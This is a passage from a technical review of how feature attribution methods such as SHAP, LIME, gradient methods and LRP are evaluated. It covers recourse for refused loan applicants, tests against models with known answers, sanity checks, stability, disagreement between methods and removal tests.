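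They tested SHAP and LIME against this standard on three lending datasets, listing up to four features for each refused applicant. They converted the features to discrete values so they could check every possible change. The table gives the results for logistic regression, as percentages of refused applicants. The first column is the percentage whom no single change could help, so no list of features could do better than that figure.

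| Dataset | No single change works | No listed feature works: SHAP | SHAP, changeable features only | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 59.0 | 77.3 | 70.3 | 92.7 |
| German credit | 25.8 | 100.0 | 65.1 | 91.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 27.6 | 46.8 | 33.1 | 65.5 |

On HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications, 41% of refused applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature. SHAP listed such a feature for a little over half of these applicants, and LIME for fewer than one in five. Non-linearity can't be the main reason, because the model is a logistic regression, which is linear up to the final conversion into a probability. The lists fail because a feature can contribute heavily to a low score even when the applicant can't change it, or when changing it alone wouldn't be enough to reach the approval threshold. Removing unchangeable features from the list helps, but on the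 German data it still leaves 65% of refused applicants without a usable reason.

Lists based on responsiveness scores contained, by construction, only features that could lead to approval when changed alone. On HELOC, 36.8% of refused applicants needed to change at least two features together, and 22.2% could not get approval by any permitted change. Every feature scores zero for both groups, so the lender needs a further check to tell them apart.

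Knowing that some change to a feature would get an applicant approved does not tell the applicant which change to make. Cheon and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with continuous features and sampled 500 changes per feature. If none of the 500 works, one can be 99% confident that fewer than about 1% of all changes would. They found an applicant using 99% of the available credit who would be approved at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approved by changing income alone only if it fell by at least 581.

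## What do tests on models with known answers show?

Researchers can test an explanation against a known answer by using a model simple enough that they can read off what each feature contributed. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, call this a white-box check. In a controlled-data check, researchers instead build the dataset so that a good model ought to rely on certain features. The white-box check is stronger, because a model can predict well without using the features the researchers intended. Both checks still need a definition of "contributed", and much of the disagreement between published tests comes from which definition they choose.

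### LIME's own test

Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They limited each model to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words it used. They used LIME to generate a ten-word explanation of each test review and computed recall, the share of the model's words that appeared in the explanation. Average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both datasets.

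A rival procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse than LIME at explaining the trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME removes many words at once, so it can find words that matter only in combination.

The test was easy in other ways. Each explanation had room for the maximum number of words a model could use, and recall doesn't penalise wrong ones. If a tree used four words in a review, LIME could list those four and six irrelevant ones and still score 100%. The models also took individual words as inputs, which are the same units LIME uses in its explanations. Recall ignores the size, order and sign of the attributions. In the worked model, the attributions (2, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 2) would all score 100%, since each includes both features. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that LIME is faithful to these models, but they tested only whether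 it finds the right features.

### Coefficients as the answer key

A stricter test also checks the order and sign of the attributions. *OpenXAI* (2022), a widely used benchmark, uses the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct explanation. It scores attributions with metrics that *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) introduced for comparing two explanations. Most of these metrics compare the k features with the largest attributions in each explanation.

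The investment example shows how they work. The coefficients are 1.05 and 10, while SHAP with a reference of zero returns 105,000 and 10,000.

| Score | What it counts | SHAP's score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | those that also have the same sign | 1 |
| Rank agreement | those that also have the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | those with the same sign and position | 0 |
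| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 0 |

SHAP has correctly reported where the money came from, but it gets zero on every score that depends on order. (When k equals the number of features, feature agreement is always 1, whatever the explanation.)

Rawal and colleagues object that these scores ignore size. Suppose an explanation gives both features positive attributions and ranks x1 first. It gets the same score whether the model's coefficients are (0.7, 0.3), (0.99, 0.01) or (0.99, 0.98), although x2 is almost irrelevant in the second model and almost as important as x1 in the third. Comparing the sizes as well would fix this weakness.

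They also object that the benchmark applies the same answer to every input. This is a fault if the explanation is supposed to report contributions, which depend on the applicant's own values, but not if it is supposed to report slopes, which are the same everywhere in a linear model.

The choice of key also favours some methods. In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) report that SmoothGrad came closer than LIME or SHAP to the coefficients OpenXAI uses as its key. This result was almost guaranteed, because SmoothGrad averages slopes, and the slopes of a logistic regression's probability are its coefficients multiplied by one common positive factor, so their order and signs match the key.

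### Contributions as the answer key

Rahnama and colleagues used a different answer key: each feature's coefficient times its value. For classifiers, they explained the log odds, the scale on which a logistic regression is exactly a weighted sum. They also tested naive Bayes, which scores each feature by how much more likely its value is in one class than in the other. Across 40 tabular datasets, they ranked features by the absolute value of their attributions and correlated that ranking with the one from the answer key.

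| Model explained | Datasets | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 20 | 0.885 | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.258 | 0.212 |
| Naive Bayes | 20 | 0.137 | 0.228 |

They conclude that LIME and SHAP pass for linear regression but fail for the classifiers, and that nobody should trust either method for high-stakes classification. They suggest that one cause is that both methods fit linear surrogates to probabilities. But they had given both methods log odds instead, so this can't explain the result for logistic regression.

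The results for individual datasets suggest another cause, the presence of categorical features. The logistic regression scores average 0.84 for LIME and 0.68 for SHAP on the six classification datasets with only numerical features, but about 0.01 for both methods on the fourteen that include categorical features.

The reference value probably accounts for part of this. Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numerical features to a mean of zero, so for them SHAP also computes the coefficient times the value. They coded categories as ones and zeros, whose mean is not zero. Suppose having a guarantor adds 2 to the log odds and 80% of applicants have one. For an applicant without a guarantor, the key is 0, but SHAP returns 2 × (0 − 0.8) = −1.6. For an applicant with one, the key is 2 and SHAP returns 0.4. SHAP gives the feature more weight when the key gives it less, because SHAP measures from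 the average applicant and the key from zero.

Rescaling the features moves the zero point, and it also changed which method scored higher on logistic regression. LIME led when the features were standardised, but SHAP led, by 0.239 to 0.165, when they were scaled to a fixed range. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed. However, the reference point can't explain all the results. On Spambase, which has 58 numerical features and no categorical ones, LIME scored 0.856 and SHAP 0.223.

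### Thousands of additive models

To go beyond linear models, Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms that they call effects. An effect can be a curve in one feature or an interaction between two or three. The formulas had between 2 and 1,024 features, some of them unused, and the effects' values served as the correct answers.

Because LIME and SHAP don't give interactions their own values, Carmichael and Scheirer wrote a matching algorithm called MatchEffects. It links each effect to the features it uses, groups everything that is connected, and compares only the group totals. To put the explanations on the same scale as the known answers, they also add the average value of each effect back to SHAP's attributions and multiply LIME's coefficients by the features' values.

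The worked model has a single effect, worth 6. SHAP's attributions of 2 and 3, plus the reference output of 1, also total 6, so they match it perfectly. Attributions of 0 and 5 would match just as well. MatchEffects therefore doesn't test how an interaction is divided, which avoids the dispute over how to divide it.

SHAP came closest to the known answers in both direction and size. Errors grew for every method as the formulas had more features, more interactions, or interactions among more features. LIME explained only 39% of the models, against 91% for SHAP. It usually failed because its altered inputs fell where a formula is undefined, such as the logarithm of a negative number. LIME's errors seemed to shrink with more features only because it had failed on the harder formulas.

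Carmichael and Scheirer then trained additive models on real data. Some were generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and others were neural networks with the same additive structure. The table gives the average cosine distance from the key. On this scale, as Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) explain in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, 0 means the two lists of contributions point the same way, 1 means they are at right angles, and 2 means they are opposite. They could not run SHAPR, the conditional version of SHAP, on data with categorical features.

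| Data and model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices, network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, network | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| HELOC, GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| HELOC, network | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits, network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look. If a model is a plain sum of groups that share no features, exact interventional SHAP values within each group must add up to the group's output minus its average. This follows from completeness, the linearity axiom and the rule that unused features get zero. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back, so exact SHAP cannot fail their test. SHAP's growing errors on the synthetic formulas must therefore come from approximation, such as sampling too few presence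 vectors when there are hundreds of features. These errors still matter to anyone who uses the software, but they aren't evidence against Shapley values.

The same reasoning helps explain why SHAPR did worse, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. In real data, features are correlated. Conditional values share credit between correlated features, and that shared credit counts as error against the answer key. The features in the synthetic formulas were independent, so the two definitions agree there, and SHAPR's larger errors probably come from the difficulty of estimating conditional averages.

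Converting slopes to contributions also makes LIME score worse. Suppose a feature's effect is x² and x is 3, so the true contribution is 9. A surrogate that follows the curve closely at that point has a slope of 6, and multiplying the slope by the feature's value gives 18. The test counts the explanation as wrong by a factor of two, even though the slope is correct.

Few of the real-data models had many interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer score how closely a model's effects match single features, where 1 is a one-to-one match and the worked model would score 0.5. For SHAP, the score was about 0.97 on COMPAS and 0.98 on the Boston data, so those models had almost no interactions. It was 0.66 on HELOC and 0.5 on the digits, where SHAP's error was also largest.

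### Objects planted in images

Researchers can't read each input's contribution directly from a large image network, so they usually control the data instead. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a dataset of circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, drawn over crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The correct explanation is a mask that covers the shape. The paper acknowledges that real photographs have no such mask, because a network may recognise a bird by the trees behind it, but states that a network trained on the shapes can reasonably be assumed to use them.

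The network probably does use pixels inside the mask, but the mask treats all of them as relevant. A network could tell a filled circle from an empty one by a small patch in the middle, and a faithful explanation would then highlight only that patch. Rawal and colleagues object more generally that image benchmarks reward an explanation for choosing the "correct" region whether or not the model used it. The same objection applies to pasted-in objects that are expected to get zero attribution.

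Other designs rely on weaker assumptions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe one that pastes objects onto scenes and gives each image two labels, one for the object and one for the scene. A faithful method should highlight different regions depending on which label the network predicts. This requires only that an object classifier rely on the object more than a scene classifier does. Researchers can then compare attributions between the two models, but the design doesn't provide correct attribution values for either.

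FunnyBirds is a set of computer-generated bird images in which the correct answers are measured from the network being explained. Researchers remove a part, such as a wing or beak, and record how much the network's output changes, so the answers don't depend on what the designers expected the network to learn. Because the researchers generate the images, they can remove a part without leaving a grey patch. This approach defines a part's contribution as the effect of removing it, so occlusion would score perfectly if it used the same parts and replacements. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design to tables, time series and black-and-white images, and found significant limitations in the nine methods they tested.

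### From known models to unknown ones

Rahnama and colleagues argue that a method that fails on simple models is very unlikely to succeed on complex ones, though they accept that success on simple models doesn't guarantee success on complex ones. Carmichael and Scheirer agree, and say that their test can expose a poor explainer but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models. The argument is sound when the method gets the answer wrong, but several of the failures above are partly differences of definition, which show only that the method computes a different quantity from the one in the answer key.

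Some recent benchmarks take their answer key from the process that generated the data. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP on synthetic tasks from XAI-Bench, an older benchmark, but the model they explain is a trained network, which may not have learned that process. *AGOP-IxG* reduces this mismatch by scoring only inputs that the network classifies correctly, although a network can classify an input correctly while relying on the wrong features.

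*AGOP-IxG* also changes the answer key between tasks. The key is the coefficient times the distance from the mean for the linear task, as in SHAP, but the slope times the input for the interaction task. In the worked model, the interaction key would give each feature an equal share, while SHAP divides the credit 40 to 60. LIME and SHAP both scored lower on the interaction task than on the linear one, but part of the drop may come from the change in the key.

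In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand instead of training them, so that each network performs one known operation. They pair each network with matching data. In one network, a categorical feature determines how much weight another feature gets. In another, some features raise the scores of all classes equally and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. These tests work like unit tests in software, and they revealed a discrepancy in how a popular library implements an attribution method. They are most convincing where every definition of attribution gives the same answer, as with features that have no effect.

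LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's outputs on altered inputs, so a trained network and a hand-built model that agree on those inputs get the same explanation. Results on additive models therefore carry over to a black box that behaves additively on the altered inputs. A user can check for this by adding up the effects of removing each feature separately and comparing the sum with the effect of removing the features together. In the worked model, the sum is 7 and the joint effect is 5, which reveals an interaction. Tests on additive models don't provide a correct answer for how to divide an interaction between features.

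## Can Shapley values, stability or agreement show that an attribution is objective?

Nobody can read the correct contributions off a large trained network, so a test has to compare attributions with something else. Zhang and colleagues, who coined "objectiveness" for how accurately an attribution map describes the network, proposed four comparisons. They use only the first, with estimated Shapley values, to measure objectiveness itself. The other three compare the map with the network's internal features ("completeness"), with the map for a half-covered image ("robustness"), and with the maps of other methods ("commonness"). Completeness here does not mean that attributions add up to the prediction.

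### The four metrics

Let a be a method's attributions for the pixels of an image, s the Shapley values estimated by sampling, and ‖·‖ the length of a vector. The first metric is

bias = average over images of | Σ sᵢ/‖s‖ − Σ aᵢ/‖a‖ | / |S|

Both sums are over S, a set of pixels with the method's highest (or lowest) attributions. Dividing by the length puts all methods on one scale, since many give only relative sizes.

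Estimating the average Shapley value over S takes fewer samples than estimating a single pixel's value to the same precision. If m samples give a single pixel's value with variance σ²/m, and the errors of different pixels are independent, the average over S has variance σ²/(m·|S|). A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the top 10% is about 102 pixels. With 1,000 samples per image, their average is about as precise as one pixel's value would be after 102,000 samples.

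This shortcut has two drawbacks. Errors inside S can cancel, so a method could swap the attributions of two pixels in S without changing its score. Noise also doesn't average out of ‖s‖, because squaring makes every error positive. If the noise in s is as large as the true values, ‖s‖ is about 1.4 times its true length, which shrinks the Shapley side of the comparison by almost 30%.

For the second metric, Zhang and colleagues cover the pixels with the smallest absolute attributions, up to 5% of the total, with the average pixel value. About 30% of the pixels disappear this way. They then measure how far the features h in the network's last convolutional layer have moved:

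feature loss = average ‖h(covered) − h(original)‖ / average ‖h(original) − mean h‖

A loss of 1 means that covering the supposedly unimportant pixels moved the features as far as a typical image lies from the average image.

The third metric covers the left, right, top or bottom half of the image, computes a new map a′ for the same class, and compares the two maps on the uncovered pixels:

instability = average of √(Σ (aᵢ − a′ᵢ)²) / ‖a‖

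The fourth is the distance between the maps a and b from two methods:

distance = average of ‖ a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖ ‖

It is 0 for maps that are identical up to scale, about 1.41 (the square root of 2) for unrelated maps, and 2 for opposite ones.

### Results on ten networks

Zhang and colleagues applied the metrics to nine explanation methods and ten image classifiers. LeNet and four ResNets classified the small pictures of CIFAR-10, while AlexNet, two VGG networks and two larger ResNets classified objects cropped from the Pascal VOC photographs. Besides LIME, Deep SHAP and the gradient methods, they tested guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back layer by layer and divides it among the units that produced it. These are some of the results for LeNet,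 where lower is better in every column:

| Method | Bias, top 10% of pixels | Bias, top 90% | Feature loss | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.54 | 6.80 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.99 | – |
| LRP | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Vanilla Gradients | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

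LIME had the lowest feature loss and by far the highest instability. Its bias was the lowest for the top 10% of pixels and the highest for the top 90%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to superpixels, because a small image contains few of them and every pixel in a superpixel gets the same value. Superpixels also explain the instability, since covering half an image changes how LIME divides the rest.

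LIME had a low feature loss on nine of the ten networks, but this doesn't prove that it found what mattered. Other methods produce noisy maps whose low-scoring pixels are scattered, so covering them destroys context across the whole image, while LIME's low-scoring pixels form connected patches. The metric also favours flat maps. If a method gave every pixel the same attribution, the pixels that made up 5% of the total attribution would be only 5% of the image, and covering so few would probably do little damage. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 5% to 10%, LIME had the lowest loss on seven networks.

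### What a Shapley reference presupposes

Zhang and colleagues treat the exact Shapley values as the ground truth because no other attribution has the same set of desirable properties. But Shapley values are unique only after someone has chosen how to represent an absent feature. Zhang and colleagues replace absent pixels with the average pixel value, and using a blurred background instead would have given different Shapley values.

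The worked model shows how much can depend on this. The table scores three attributions for x1·x2 at (2, 3). For each attribution, S contains only the feature it ranks first.

| Attribution | Bias, reference (1, 1) | Bias, reference (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with reference (1, 1): (2, 3) | 0 | 0.12 |
| Removing each feature alone: (3, 4) | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Slopes: (3, 2) | 0.28 | 0.12 |

With the first reference, the SHAP values are exactly right and the slopes are far off. With the second, the Shapley values are (3, 3), so the slopes and the original SHAP values are equally accurate, and the removal effects are more accurate than both. If S contains both features, the slopes have a bias of 0 under the first reference, even though they rank the features in the wrong order according to that reference.

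Zhang and colleagues reply that their metric doesn't favour methods based on Shapley values, since LRP showed less bias than Deep SHAP. On LeNet it did so for every share of pixels they tried, from the top 10% to the bottom 90%, though on AlexNet Deep SHAP did better for the bottom 70% and 90%. But Deep SHAP only approximates Shapley values, so its greater bias shows that the approximation is poor on these networks. A method that computed Shapley values exactly, with the same average pixel as the reference, would have no bias, while a method that measured slopes perfectly would score worse for doing so.

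The metric is therefore a good test of software that claims to estimate Shapley values. It works as a test of objectivity only for people who already accept that definition of a contribution and that reference.

### A stable map of the wrong thing

Guided backpropagation had the lowest instability on nine of the ten networks and was practically tied for the lowest on LeNet. A year earlier, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly depend on what the network has learned.

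The main test checks whether attribution maps change when random weights replace the network's trained ones. It randomises the weights layer by layer, starting at the output and working down, and also randomises single layers separately. Maps from Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, changed. Maps from guided backpropagation did not change in any of the networks or datasets, even though a network with random weights can no longer classify anything.

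In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. Guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat this time, but they still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, so a viewer could easily mistake them for a sensible explanation.

The maps look sensible because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no trained model. Convolutional filters respond differently at an edge than in a uniform patch, even when their weights are random. This probably explains the good stability score too. Covering the left half of a photograph doesn't move the edges in the right half, so an edge detector would also have an instability close to zero, except along the border of the covered area.

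*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compares the two kinds of score more directly. The study randomised a network layer by layer and tracked two metrics. Infidelity, the squared error in using the attribution to predict how the output will change, rose sharply from the second or third layer. Max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map under small changes to the input, stayed almost the same, so this stability score could not distinguish the trained network from the randomised one.

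One difficulty with the randomisation test is how to compare the maps from before and after randomisation. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients multiply gradients by the input, so a bird in the picture remains visible in the map after many layers have been randomised, but the signs are scrambled almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the two maps fell to about zero when they kept the signs but stayed high when they used absolute values. Similarly, replacing x1·x2 with −x1·x2 in the worked model changes the SHAP values from (2, 3) to (−2, −3), a change that is visible only if the display shows signs. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also reports that LRP's maps still show a bird's outline after several blocks of weights have been randomised.

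*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original comparison doesn't separate the model's effect on the map from other influences. On tasks built to remove those influences, guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients did equally well. So failing the original test may not show that guided backpropagation is a poor method for every task. The test still shows that, on ordinary image classifiers, guided backpropagation can produce maps that look right and remain stable without depending on the learned weights.

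Passing a randomisation check is weak evidence that an attribution is correct. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. A method that reversed the sign of every SHAP value would pass, because its results change whenever the model does, yet it would be wrong about the direction of every contribution. Their table of published results has no entry for LIME or KernelSHAP, but a pass would be little evidence for either method, because new weights that change the model's outputs will nearly always change the attributions too.

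### How stable should an explanation be?

Many people expect similar inputs to have similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned this into a number, the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the attribution vector for x. The estimate finds the nearby input whose explanation differs most from that of x, relative to its distance from x. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, the search covers only real examples in the test set.

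On a two-dimensional toy problem, LIME and SHAP gave neighbouring inputs stable explanations when the classifier was linear, but quite different ones when it was a neural network. Adding a little noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the predicted probability but sometimes changed LIME's map greatly. An invisible change to one photograph lowered the probability of "bull mastiff" from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map.

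Overall, methods that alter the input were less stable than gradient methods. For LIME, some of this instability may be sampling noise, because dividing a small random difference by a very small distance gives a very large number.

The estimate also depends on what a method measures. For a linear model 10·x, the slope is 10 everywhere, so a gradient method has L = 0. The SHAP value is 10 times the distance from the reference, so SHAP has L = 10, though neither method is wrong. For the worked model near (2, 3), L is about 2.56 for SHAP and 1 for the slopes, while a method that always returned (1, 1) would get a perfect score of 0.

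Zhang and colleagues' half-covering metric has a similar problem with interactions. Setting x2 to its reference value removes the interaction, which lowers the SHAP value of x1 from 2 to 1. This change is correct because the model responds to x1 differently once x2 is covered, but the metric counts it as instability. Zhang and colleagues concede that covering part of an image affects the attributions of the rest "to some extent", but the metric cannot subtract the legitimate part of that change.

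Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation's purpose determines whether it should be more stable than the model it explains. If someone is debugging a classifier that relies erratically on background noise, the explanation should show this, and so should be erratic too. Someone studying the phenomenon behind the data wants to know which features the model uses consistently, and may need an explanation more stable than the model.

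Later theory mostly links the stability of explanations to the smoothness of the model. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves bounds under which SHAP more reliably gives similar explanations for nearby inputs when the model is smoother. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that for SmoothGrad and C-LIME, L is at most the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the width of the noise, so doubling σ halves the bound. That stability comes from averaging over a wider neighbourhood, which loses local detail, as a wide kernel does.

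Experiments give different results on LIME's stability because they change different things. Pereira and colleagues, in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, added small noise to the rows of 32 tabular datasets. For models with F1 scores of 90% to 95%, on rows that every model classified correctly, average sensitivity was 0.181 for LIME and 1.362 for KernelSHAP. LIME was therefore the more stable method on tables, which have no superpixels to redraw, although it did poorly on images. KernelSHAP's result may also be partly due to using only 200 samples, which is too few to determine the regression when a dataset has hundreds of features (one had 1,776).

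*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) instead repeated the same explanation with different random seeds, and LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. But SHAP was less stable when the researchers converted age from a number into bands. Its attribution for age moved 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's, partly because the two methods define an attribution differently.

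More stable methods aren't necessarily more accurate either. In the tabular benchmark, LIME was more stable than KernelSHAP, but its average faithfulness on the rows that all models got right was lower in every performance range. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), which used logistic regression and naive Bayes models with known contributions, LIME was the least stable method and the most accurate. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) acknowledges that a completely unfaithful method can get the maximum score on its own stability measure. It adds that a faithful method can score badly when two features are almost equally important, because a little randomness can swap their order.

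Instability is still worth measuring because it can reveal a misleading attribution without a ground truth, even though stability doesn't show that an attribution is correct. If rerunning LIME on the same applicant changes the top reason for a refusal, at least one of the two lists gives a misleading order.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" in a different sense. It calls an explanation stable if revealing a few more features to the model, beyond those the explanation selected, rarely changes the prediction. LIME and SHAP can select almost the same parts of an image and still differ widely on this measure. It tests whether the selected features are enough to keep the prediction from changing, and an explanation can pass or fail regardless of how much it varies between runs.

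### When methods agree

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on LeNet, LRP and Gradient × Input were the closest pair, at a distance of 0.72. Most other pairs were near 1.41, the value for unrelated maps. They conclude that LRP, Gradient × Input and Deep SHAP verify one another. But in a ReLU network without bias terms, the version of LRP they used gives the same result as Gradient × Input, as Adebayo and colleagues note, citing a proof by Ancona and others. Real networks have bias terms, so the maps differ somewhat, but they are still similar because the two methods use similar formulas.

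Deep SHAP's agreement with other methods was also inconsistent. Its distance from Gradient × Input was about 0.65 on one of the large ResNets and 1.41 on all four small ones. On LeNet, it was about 1.3 from both methods it was supposed to agree with, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

In the worked model, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and equally weighted LIME all return (2, 3), while Gradient × Input and Occlusion both return (3, 4). The methods within each group agree because they treat the interaction the same way. Choosing the most common result would therefore favour whichever definition happened to have more implementations. Zhang and colleagues warn that methods can share a bias, so a low distance between their attributions is at most a hint of reliability.

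### When methods disagree

Practitioners are more familiar with disagreement. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which named the problem in 2022, began with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared. They worried when the methods chose different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs.

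The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets:

- On a neural network for COMPAS, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants.
- On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position.
- On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over superpixels, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 over single pixels.

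The researchers suggest that disagreement grows with the complexity of the model, because complex models are harder to approximate. Their results point at least as strongly to another cause, which is that the methods define attribution differently. On tabular data, Vanilla Gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, so they would disagree even on a linear model with no approximation error.

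They also asked 25 researchers and practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would trust. When participants judged that the two explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it appeared and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgment of plausibility. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts at work, half relied on personal rules such as a favourite algorithm, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The numbers are small, but nobody described an established procedure for resolving conflicts.

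Sarpong and Commey have since proposed a procedure for deciding whether two methods substantively disagree. An analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output, in the same units of input. The analyst then compares their reference values and their treatment of absent features, and estimates each method's sampling error using more samples. A difference counts as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks. Most published examples would not qualify, because slopes and Shapley values were never supposed to match. Even with this procedure, the applicant would not know which list of reasons to act on.

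Another response is to change the model itself. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers part of the training objective, so developers can increase or decrease it. If this training makes the model closer to linear, its explanations may become easier to trust. But once developers can train for agreement, it is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

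*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP attributions can also differ between models that make the same predictions. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks on chest X-rays, all with near-perfect accuracy scores. InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations under the heatmap method LayerCAM, but its stability score was 17.3% lower under the closely related Grad-CAM++, which ranked DenseNet201 first. Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the attribution method behind any claim of stability, since a developer could otherwise choose the method that makes its product look most stable.

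Some researchers now test attributions by intervening on the model instead of measuring agreement. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a network's activity into simpler parts, to find features inside a model. It then compares the SHAP values of those features with the measured effects of editing the model. Most of the associations between the two disappeared after correction for the number of tests. Explanations of single inputs kept an advantage over global ones in predicting the direction of an effect, but not in ranking effects by importance.

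## Do removal tests measure faithfulness?

A removal test alters some of an input's features, runs the model again and checks whether the output changes as the attribution implies. It needs no ground truth, because it judges the attribution against the model's new output. However, the choice of how to alter the features often determines which explanation scores best, so a removal test measures faithfulness only to the model's behaviour under the chosen alterations.

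### The main tests

Some tests use the sizes of the attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as the average squared error in using an attribution vector φ to predict changes in the output:

infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random vector of changes to the features, and lower scores are better. The product I·φ multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so the formula treats attributions as slopes. SHAP values are contributions, so each must be divided by its feature's distance from the reference before scoring. In the worked model, x2 is two units from its reference, so SHAP's (2, 3) becomes (2, 1.5). The converted values correctly predict that removing both features lowers the output by 1·2 + 2·1.5 = 5, while the unconverted values predict 8.

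Faithfulness correlation is more lenient. It draws random sets S of a fixed size, replaces the features in S with reference values to get x∖S, and computes

corr(sum of φi over S, f(x) − f(x∖S))

Correlation doesn't depend on scale. With one feature per set, the worked model gives only two points to correlate, so (2, 3) and (0, 100) both get a perfect score of 1.

Other tests use only the ranking of features by attribution. Let R be the k features with the highest attributions, and let x_R be the input that keeps R and has reference values everywhere else. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were first defined for text, where removal means deleting words. Deletion and insertion increase k from zero to the number of features and measure the area under the curve of outputs. The prediction gap tests, PGI for important features and PGU for unimportant ones, add random noise to those features instead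 of removing them. The last two columns give the scores for the two possible rankings in the worked model, with k = 1 for tests that need a fixed k and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Test | Formula | Good score | x2 first | x1 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | f(x) − f(x∖R) | high | 4 | 3 |
| Sufficiency | f(x) − f(x_R) | low | 3 | 4 |
| Deletion | area under f(x∖R) as k grows | low | 2.75 | 3.25 |
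| Insertion | area under f(x_R) as k grows | high | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| PGI | average absolute change with noise on R | high | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| PGU | average absolute change with noise on the rest | low | 0.24 | 0.16 |

PGI and PGU give the better score to the ranking that scores worse on the other four tests. Equal noise on both features moves the output in proportion to their slopes, and x1 has the larger slope.

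### Reference values can reverse the result

With reference values of (0, 2) instead of (1, 1), removing x2 lowers the model's output by 2 instead of 4, and removing x1 lowers it by 6 instead of 3. The ranking with x1 first then scores better on all four removal tests, although the model and the input are the same.

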